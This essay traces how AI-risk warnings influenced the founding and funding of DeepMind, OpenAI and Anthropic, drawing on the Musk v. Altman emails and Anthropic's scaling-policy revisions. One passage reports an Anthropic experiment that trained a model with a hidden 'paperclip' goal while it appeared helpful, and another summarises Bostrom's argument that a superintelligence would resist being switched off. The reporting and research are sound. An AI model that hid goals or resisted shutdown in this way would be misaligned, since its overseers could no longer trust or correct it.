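Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is the clearest case of an investor moved by a warning. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records a call and follow-up emails in which Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the value of the Singularity Institute's work. Tallinn said the institute had first brought the problem of AI risk to his attention. He put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits" and the chance that someone would create AGI within two decades at 10% or more.

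He told Karnofsky that the world needed many more research groups that took safety seriously, "be they commercial or not", and that he knew of only two to five. He also expected any breakthrough to come from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups. DeepMind fits that description well, but the published exchange never names the company, so it shows only his general reasons for funding such a group.

Tallinn also saw danger in competition. He suggested in one email that groups with rival AGI systems would feel "enormous strategic pressure" to make theirs the most powerful and to sabotage the others. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic a decade later, was also on the original call and doubted that anyone understood the problem well enough to help. He said that if AI was a bomb, people's attempts to defuse it might be the actions most likely to set it off.

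Commenting on the online post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn said he had joined only the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He was also a director for a time, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile *Jaan Tallinn*. As a director he had a voice in the company's decisions, but a 1% stake would not have let him block one. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he said he had aimed to "displace money that doesn't care" and judged that the strategy had failed.

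That strategy works only when worried investors take the place of indifferent ones. If a company cannot find other investors, a worried investor's money makes it bigger. If others are competing to invest, the worried investor displaces one of them, but a small stake gives little control over what the company does. Tallinn seems to have been in the second situation, since DeepMind's later backers included Horizons Ventures, the fund of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing.

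Hassabis himself warned Elon Musk about AI. According to a 2023 *New York Times* report relayed by Benzinga, Hassabis told Musk in 2012 that Musk's plan to colonise Mars would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow the settlers there. Musk was speechless and invested soon afterwards. The story comes from recollection, and accounts differ on whether they spoke in 2012 or 2013. If it is accurate, the head of an AI company raised money by telling an investor how dangerous his product might become.

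Soon after investing, Musk told CNBC in 2014 that he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" and was not looking for a profit (Shen 2017). Three years later he told *Vanity Fair*, in an interview quoted in Inverse, that the stake had given him "more visibility" into how fast AI was improving. It gave him information but did not by itself make DeepMind more careful. Mallaby reports that Musk also boasted about the investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, which may have helped to prompt Google's bid. If so, it was a small example of Bostrom's attention hazard, because Musk feared AI in the hands of a large corporation and had drawn one's attention to the leading laboratory.

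### The sale to Google and its safety conditions

DeepMind had no product to sell, and Hassabis disliked the time he spent raising money. In January 2014 Google bought the company, for $500 million according to Benzinga or as much as $650 million by other accounts. Facebook had offered more, but in Mallaby's account Hassabis turned the offer down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to consider AI more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly for its computing power. Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind, by his own account to safeguard it for humanity.

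Google agreed to the founders' two safety conditions for the sale, which were that it not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that it set up an ethics board to oversee the company's work. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, pushed hardest for the board. The conditions are good evidence that the founders meant what they said about risk, because they limited what a buyer could do with an expensive purchase. But they were hard to enforce, because once Google owned the company, the founders' main remaining threat was to leave.

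The board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk and another investor, Reid Hoffman, heard DeepMind's plans. By the end of the year both were backing OpenAI, a rival that its founders created partly because they feared leaving AGI to DeepMind and Google. Mallaby writes that the two men used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. Google never published the board's membership, and the board does not appear to have met again.

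DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make them more independent of Google and have outsiders oversee any AGI they built. Google ended the talks in 2021. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out building weapons, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. The sale contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the original promise about military use still binds the company.

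Competition also ended the hope of a single careful project. Five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge. He moved researchers onto shared code and set them defined goals, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby. Within two and a half years, Google's Gemini models ranked above OpenAI's on benchmarks.

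In the same interview, Mallaby said that Hassabis thinks he is succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward. This account is third-hand, so the wording may not be his. Hassabis sounded more cheerful at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), saying that the broad arc of his original plan had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps". The remarks are compatible because the Stanford interviewer had asked about his ambition to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, which concerns invention more than stewardship.

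### Whether DeepMind needed the warners

Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky in 2023 with helping DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously. The known facts support Altman about the introduction to an investor. Whether DeepMind would have failed without it depends on what other funding the founders could have found.

Little money was available in 2010 for a company with such an aim. Ben Goertzel, an American AGI researcher for whom Legg had once worked, was funding a small amount of work on his own system through commercial side projects. Legg could have continued as an academic on his Swiss research grant, but such a grant would not have paid for a company. Hassabis had run a games studio and knew how to raise money, but investors who wanted a product within a few years had little reason to back him. Google might instead have hired the founders directly. Tallinn told Karnofsky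 in 2011 that Google was already working on AGI.

In the autumn of 2012, a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large technology companies began competing for researchers. By the end of that year, Mallaby reports, Thiel had decided against putting more money into DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. An investor who was there to watch over a dangerous technology would have had more reason to stay as it came closer, so Thiel seems to have wanted to back an unfashionable idea cheaply. His decision also left DeepMind more dependent on finding a rich buyer.

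Without the introduction to Thiel, Hassabis and Legg might have waited about two years for the market to change, joined Google as employees, or given up. A two-year delay could have mattered a good deal to DeepMind, which used those two years to recruit a strong team and teach a program to play Atari games. It is much less clear that the delay would have mattered to the field as a whole, since Google Brain and Hinton's group did not depend on Thiel.

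The introduction depended on Yudkowsky and his conference, but it may not have depended on his warning. Biggs's test is to change the belief and ask whether the outcome changes. If Yudkowsky had remained the enthusiast of 2000 and run a conference only about the wonders of superintelligence, Thiel would probably still have paid for it, and Hassabis and Legg would still have had good reason to go there to find him. By the same test, Tallinn's investment did depend on the warning, which gave him his stated reason for investing, but he joined after DeepMind already had money. The ethics board and the military restriction depended on the warning most of all, since a founder who saw no danger would hardly have bargained for them. They did little to restrain Google once it owned the company.

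## OpenAI, 2015: a rival founded because AI could not be stopped

By 2015 Google owned DeepMind, the leading laboratory trying to build AGI, so OpenAI's founders, unlike DeepMind's, had a competitor in mind from the start. Their reasoning is also better documented, because Elon Musk's later lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI made many of their private emails public, including several from the months before the launch.

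### The warnings that reached Musk and Altman

In *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine could destroy people without hating them, because almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off. He added that the first project to succeed might gain enough power to dominate the world. Readers could therefore come away fearing the machine, its owner, or both. Bostrom also warned against racing, drawing on the model of competing teams he had published with Armstrong and Shulman.

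Musk recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Pasick (2014) reported in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He compared its developers to a man who summons a demon, sure that he can control it. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* also quotes him as saying he was "increasingly inclined" to want national and perhaps international oversight.

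In early January 2015, Musk attended a conference in Puerto Rico on AI's opportunities and dangers, held by the Future of Life Institute, a young American non-profit. Leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reports that he said he agreed with the researchers who thought safety important. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, reported that most of the money would pay for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics.

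This was a very large gift for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of Bostrom's institute at Oxford and Yudkowsky's in California at about $1 million each, so Musk's gift equaled about five years of their combined spending. Until then, he had responded to the warnings only through mitigation.

In February 2015, Altman was president of Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups. That month, in his essay *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He wrote that a machine might wipe people out through indifference, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen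 on the subject.

Altman published the second half, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, in the first week of March, and Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported it that week. He asked the United States and all other governments to regulate the technology, which he thought was probably still decades away. Officials would look for groups training such a system, and companies would periodically show them what their systems could do. Beyond some level of capability, developers might have to use computers cut off from any network, have a person approve each round of self-improvement and let outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted these safeguards would prevent anything but accidents.

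Altman wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys" rather than slow everyone, because much depended on what happened with the first such machine. He wanted rules that did little to slow innovation, and plenty of government money for groups that obeyed them. These measures were meant to help a careful developer build the machine first, and someone who wanted that might also found a laboratory to do it.

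He thanked Holden Karnofsky and especially Dario Amodei, among others, for reading drafts. Karnofsky and Amodei had both taken part in the 2011 call with Jaan Tallinn about the Singularity Institute. He also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran that institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### From the warning to a laboratory

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Within a few lines he proposed a new laboratory. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court record.

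He began by asking whether AI could be stopped and answered "almost definitely not", without giving evidence. Even if he was right, that would not mean that AI must arrive soon, or that nobody can influence how carefully people build it. His own essay had proposed ways to do so less than three months earlier.

He then wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He did not explain why. In terms of the founder's inequality, he assumed that the new laboratory would be less dangerous than Google and left out *r*, the risk added by one more competitor.

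Altman then proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at YC. He thought they could recruit many of the top researchers, out of a group of roughly 50. A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would receive "startup-like compensation if it works". He ended by promising to comply with all regulation and support it aggressively. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

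A month later Altman sent a fuller plan, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The laboratory would "create the first general AI" and use it to give power to individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people. When it was not obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, a board of five, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide.

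The June email also mentions a "regulation letter". Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a list of the trial exhibits, takes this to be a planned public call for AI regulation. Altman proposed to wait until the laboratory was under way, then publish the letter as his thoughts on what constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support it by then. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

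A laboratory might well have given the letter more authority. But under the plan, the new competitor would come before the rules that might restrain it. Its founders could start the laboratory with almost no outside help, but they depended on other people to make the rules. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, about nine months after Altman had asked governments to act. The first government safety institute opened eight years later.

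In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, repeated the claim that AI could not be stopped and gave reasons. They wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They pointed to the enormous benefits, the falling cost and the rapidly growing number of developers. The claim had become truer partly because people had acted on it, since OpenAI was itself one of the new developers and its success had drawn in others.

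### Fear of the machine and fear of its owner

The early documents contain both fears a reader could take from Bostrom. The fear of the machine appears mostly in plans for controlling what the laboratory released. In October 2015 Altman suggested a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent for any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk wrote that he would give OpenAI time he owed his other companies because, if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief".

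The same email shows the other fear, that a single company or person would control AI. Musk wanted to call the laboratory "Freemind" to signal the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April, a *New York Times* reporter asked him about Mark Zuckerberg's dismissal of his fears. Musk replied that AI required caution and that no single company or person should control it, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI."

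After the launch, Musk repeatedly brought up DeepMind's lead in his emails. In February 2018 his adviser Shivon Zilis, a go-between with OpenAI, told him that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Demis Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he himself could do it. In December he wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis".

These messages show what rivals believed about Hassabis, but do not show that he wanted such power. During the years Musk wrote them, Hassabis and his colleagues were trying to persuade Google to accept outside oversight of any AGI they built.

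Someone who mainly fears the machine has reason to want fewer projects, a slower pace and some secrecy, while someone who mainly fears its owner has reason to start a rival and publish the results. If the danger from the owner is counted, the founder's inequality can hold even for a laboratory that is no more careful than the leader. Suppose the chance of an accident is 10% whoever builds AGI first, and Google would add 10 percentage points of danger by keeping the power to itself. A rival that would share the power and has a 30% chance of building AGI first would reduce the total danger by 3 points.

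When OpenAI launched, its founders argued that many AIs of similar strength, in many hands, would keep any single bad one in check. Six days later the blogger Scott Alexander criticized this argument in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He accepted that it works if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. But Bostrom and others feared a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from far below human ability to far above it within weeks. In that case there may never be a balance of similar AIs, and publishing the research helps whoever is least careful.

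On 2 January 2016 an acquaintance sent the critique to Musk, who forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students on Geoffrey Hinton's winning image-recognition team in 2012, replied within the hour. He agreed that, in a hard takeoff, open research could make it easier for an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

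Sutskever's reply shows that the founders privately expected to give up openness, and that one of its uses in the meantime was to attract researchers, so it is hard to treat openness as their considered answer to the danger. Of the two fears, the fear of a single owner better explains why they started a rival, since Musk could have kept paying for safety research through the grants programme he had funded in January. But that fear also depended on the warnings, because people would worry about Google ruling the world with AGI only if they already believed AGI could confer such power.

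### How the rivalry changed OpenAI

OpenAI was competing with other AI labs before it launched. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day, and he proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI had offered its founding staff $175,000 each, and the day after the launch it gave them all another $100,000. Musk had already insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment, ten times the figure under discussion, so that the project would not sound "hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook.

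Higher salaries show how quickly a new competitor can change what an established one does, though they do not by themselves make AI more dangerous. Competition soon led Musk to question OpenAI's structure as well. In December 2016 he wrote that making it a non-profit might have been a mistake, because DeepMind was moving very fast and OpenAI's "sense of urgency is not as high". The non-profit structure was meant to protect the mission from commercial pressure, but he thought it had also made the staff less hurried.

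In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to be "in the business of building safe AGI": the best AI results every year, about eight times as many graphics processors as soon as possible, twice as many staff within about 18 months, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". The list is in a memo that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit. No item on the list was about safety, but the memo was a weekly progress report for Musk, not a full account of the laboratory's work.

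Musk and the others agreed that summer that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm, then fell out over who would run it. On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, a co-founder and later OpenAI's president, wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded Musk that OpenAI's purpose was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create one, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could do the same.

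Musk replied that he had had enough. He left the board in February 2018, telling Zilis that OpenAI had little chance of being a serious force if he concentrated on AI at Tesla, his car company. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 and took money from Microsoft. Altman defended this to Musk in 2020 by saying that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". In 2023 Musk founded a competing company, xAI, so DeepMind now had two rivals that grew out of the wish to keep one man from controlling AGI.

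### What the trial left undecided

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning a non-profit into a business. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the advisory jury deliberated for two hours, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

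The verdict therefore did not establish the founders' motives. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* quotes a trial lawyer's view that even the central legal question, how far a non-profit may restructure after making commitments to donors, went unanswered. A ruling for Musk on that question would have concerned what happened to OpenAI after 2017, so it would not have shown whether fear of AI motivated the founders in 2015.

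At the trial Altman testified that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". This helped his defence by casting Musk as the person seeking control. The 2015 emails are better evidence because they predate the dispute, but in them Altman was asking a rich man for money, and he knew from Musk's public statements what Musk feared.

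### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Altman posted a photograph of himself with the musician Grimes and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, according to Time (2023), had spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI would probably kill everyone. Yet Altman also wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI (quoted in The Spectator's *The end is nigh*). Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

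The article reposted in *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman's compliment to Yudkowsky may have been trolling, and Altman must have known it would hurt. The records from 2015 give limited support to the compliment. Neither the May email nor the June plan mentions Yudkowsky, and Altman's essay thanks the head of Yudkowsky's institute but not Yudkowsky himself. Yudkowsky had spent years making AI risk respectable enough for Bostrom, Musk and Altman to take up. This influence was real, but less direct than his influence on DeepMind, whose founders he introduced to Peter Thiel.

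Yudkowsky rejects any credit for the result. He had already written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else the people involved had done with their lives mattered by comparison. On a podcast in early 2023 he recalled crying alone at night after the launch and thinking that humanity would "not rise above". His verdict follows from his belief that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. If he is right, even a well-meaning non-profit has no safety reason to compete with Google. Someone who thinks control is possible but difficult could judge the same history less harshly.

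### Ambition, money and curiosity

Altman, Musk and their colleagues may have wanted to build AGI for reasons largely unrelated to its dangers. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which received Musk's $10 million, told Axios after the trial that the motive was power. Musk's demand in 2017 for a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive fits that view, as does Altman's interest in the same post. That autumn, two of Altman's co-founders, who had worked with him for nearly two years, told him they did not understand why the title mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" The emails are unlikely to settle the question for anyone else, since even these colleagues were unsure.

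Money explains less about OpenAI's founding in 2015 than about its later years. Facebook had verbally offered one founding researcher about $1.25 million a year, several times what OpenAI paid. Altman wrote in 2018 that he was "not doing this for the money anyway" and planned to take no shares. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake is now worth about $30 billion, but it comes from a corporate structure created after he joined. In September 2017, however, he and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions about control.

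Scientific interest is harder to separate from fear, because both grow with the belief that AGI is possible. Altman had studied in Stanford's AI laboratory, and in his essay he complained that people were not impressed enough by recent progress. In June 2015, while planning OpenAI, he said that AI would probably end the world but that there would be "great companies" first. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten in 2026, calls this the one time Altman was completely honest. More seriously, he points out that Altman and Musk both warned of extinction before they had AI companies to promote, which counts against the theory that their warnings began as sales talk. This evidence is stronger for Musk, who warned more than a year before OpenAI's launch, than for Altman, whose essay came only three months before he proposed a laboratory.

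Musk's money is the part of OpenAI that depended most clearly on the warnings. He gave $38 million in the early years, according to AP, though he has publicly claimed about $100 million. He also promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. He would have been hard to replace, since in October 2015 Gates had not committed and Altman expected nothing from Zuckerberg, who had his own AI laboratory. Without the warnings, Altman could still have started an AI company through YC, because investors were already keen on the field. It would probably have been an ordinary start-up, with less money at first and no promise to hold its technology for the world.

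## Anthropic, 2021–2026: building at the frontier in order to make it safer

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they did not trust its leaders with AGI, much as OpenAI's founders had not trusted Google. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had by then been discussing AI catastrophe for about ten years. After the 2011 call with Jaan Tallinn, he debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, and the written record of that conversation runs to 62 pages. He did not work in the technology industry at the time, so he had no AI product to promote.

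In July 2017 Amodei told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. He feared that as more organisations saw how powerful AI could be, they would enter an "arms race" and neglect safety. He hoped to get them to cooperate instead.

That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. He later told *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman did not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This account relies on Hedley's memory of an argument he lost, but it is consistent with OpenAI's emails from the same year, which are full of worry about DeepMind's lead. So Amodei's circle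 had tried to arrange a common rule for all labs before they founded their own.

### The split of 2020–21

While Amodei hoped for cooperation, he was also making OpenAI's models much larger. He co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. He wanted larger models partly for safety reasons, because he hoped to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour and needed a model that could discuss human values. His colleagues also worked out "scaling laws", formulas that predict how a model improves as its size, data and computing power increase.

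According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei argued for building GPT-3 as fast as possible but not releasing it immediately, so that OpenAI could use its lead to make the model safe. He wanted to use 10,000 of the most powerful chips available, at a time when a few dozen was considered a lot. Some colleagues preferred to go more gradually.

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Amodei and his allies came to believe that Sam Altman had already made up his mind about this and the Microsoft deal when he asked for their views. Several of them complained to board members, and then they left. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023.

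Amodei told *Fortune* that year that the people who left OpenAI shared two beliefs. They thought language models would keep improving almost without limit as computing power increased, and that scaling up required strong safeguards. OpenAI's leaders also held the first belief and had publicly endorsed the second, so the quarrel was largely about who should make the decisions. Hao concludes that it was about power as well as safety.

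The belief in scaling also made the founders hurry. If each generation of models costs far more to train than the last, a new company that waits too long can never catch up. One of those who left told Hao, "we're on a clock". Their departure also carried a risk that the founder's inequality leaves out, because a new lab that recruits a rival's most safety-minded staff may leave that rival less careful.

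### The argument for working on frontier models

Anthropic set out its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10% and said that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave reliably well. It argued that a lab must build the most capable models to study their safety.

Anthropic gave several reasons for building frontier models. Some dangers, such as strategic deception, may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety changes as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. Paying to use another company's model would not be enough, because much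 of the research involves examining or retraining the model.

Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off", since research meant to improve safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology. It also hoped to influence the rest of the industry through what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company's safeguards pressure the others to match them.

This argument adds a benefit to the founder's inequality. Let *b* be the amount by which the new lab's safety work lowers the danger at every rival. Entering then lowers the total danger when

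*r < w × (d_o − d_s) + (1 − w) × b*

With the earlier figures of 20% for *d_o*, 10% for *d_s* and 0.3 for *w*, the new lab could add up to 3 percentage points of risk and still do good. If its research also makes every rival 2 points safer, the limit rises to 4.4 points. Even a lab with a 5% chance of being first could then add up to 2.4 points. The case for Anthropic therefore holds even if it doesn't win, as long as its rivals use what it learns.

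In his notes on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. He also complained that the essay did not discuss anyone's incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all gain by accelerating AI development.

Anthropic also considered a "pessimistic scenario" in which nobody can make advanced AI safe. It said it should assume that this might be the case until it had enough evidence to rule it out. In this scenario, it would try to prove that such systems could not be made safe and "sound the alarm" so that the world could prevent them from being built. Anthropic would be no safer than other labs and its methods would not help them, so its only remaining safety benefit would be the warning. The warning's success would depend on whether governments and competitors believed a company that was still selling AI.

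### Safety work and the norms that spread

The best early evidence that Anthropic meant what it said is its decision to hold back the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the market that Anthropic might have had. Anthropic began to offer Claude more widely only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This account is the company's own, but it describes a costly delay that followed from a warning, which counts against the claim that labs respond to warnings only by racing.

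Anthropic has also done research that a company without its own large model would struggle to do. In 2023 Vox described a plan to train a version of Claude whose secret goal was to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing helpful. The researchers wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned the team not to assume that the deception would survive, since training might eliminate it because deception is inefficient.

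Anthropic said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. This is an imperfect measure of how much effort the company puts into safety, because one week is a small sample and some safety work depends more on staff than on computing power. Still, the figure is low for a company founded on the view that safety research needs powerful models.

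Anthropic influenced other companies through its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which set out the safeguards it would need before building more dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same approach.

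Anthropic (2023) credited Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models, with developing the general framework for its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, noted at the time that the government was also urging companies to adopt such policies. Without Anthropic, another lab might have adopted one first, and rivals had reasons to follow besides Anthropic's example. But Anthropic's acceptance of the rules made it harder for other companies to call them impractical.

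### Whether its releases pushed rivals

In *Core views*, Anthropic said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and generally would not publish research that did. Some early supporters understood it to have promised more. According to a summary of the critique *What could be more topical on the EAF*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. In the written statement, Anthropic made a weaker promise to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new capabilities, which left it free to compete.

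In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best of the day. Claude 2, which it released that July, could read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times ChatGPT's limit. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which many programmers came to prefer for large projects. That October it beat OpenAI to offering an early version of an AI agent that could operate a computer, though the agent worked poorly.

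These dates show that Anthropic competed on capabilities, but not that its rivals moved faster because of it. OpenAI released its own browser agent in January 2025, only three months after Anthropic's, so it had probably been building one already. Anthropic may have affected the timing of OpenAI's release more than the decision to build the agent.

Anthropic's effect on the market is clearer. It raised $13 billion in September 2025, and Weber and Renbarger (2025) wrote in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* that there were now five serious competitors, where a year earlier it had looked like a contest between Google and OpenAI. By June 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI probably took a competitor of that size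 into account when planning its work.

OpenAI and Anthropic also put competitive pressure on each other. OpenAI cut prices to a fifth of their previous level in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that relies this heavily on new models may lose much of its income if it delays one for six months, so holding back is far more expensive than it was in 2022.

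### The promise to pause

The first Responsible Scaling Policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by an AI model. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Claude 2 was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

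In its scaling policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the safety requirements for them. It described this promise to the British government as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". In February 2026, version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the promise with narrower ones.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
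|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Pause training or delay release | Delay if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker |
| Rivals build dangerous models | This does not excuse Anthropic for doing the same | Rivals' conduct affects the decision, because total risk depends on every developer |
| Requirements for more powerful models | Set the tests for each new level before training models at the level below | Publish safety goals that are "not hard commitments" |

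The company had loosened some requirements earlier. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to set the tests for each level in advance, because dangerous capabilities did not emerge in distinct groups. On 14 May 2025 it decided that level 3 security need not protect a model from sophisticated insiders, saying the threats did not require it. It activated level 3 safeguards the same month. The core promise to pause, which the company had explicitly reaffirmed in version 2.0 in 2024, remained in place through these changes.

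Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the evidence about risk was too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most powerful models on its own. RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

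The last reason is the most awkward for Anthropic, because the company had originally promised to stop in exactly this case, when it could build a dangerous model but could not secure it. Anthropic says it had hoped governments would see the danger and help by the time such models arrived. It could still have kept its promise by pausing without them, but it now thought that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

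A pause reverses the founder's original decision, so the same inequality applies. If the careful lab pauses, the world loses the chance that it will be first but gains from any slowdown in the race that follows. In its explanation, Anthropic considers only the loss. In Gan's model, where all the labs are equally dangerous, a lab that holds back alone still makes a catastrophe considerably less likely. Anthropic could answer that it is safer than its rivals, but its case would then rest on a judgement about itself that outsiders cannot easily check.

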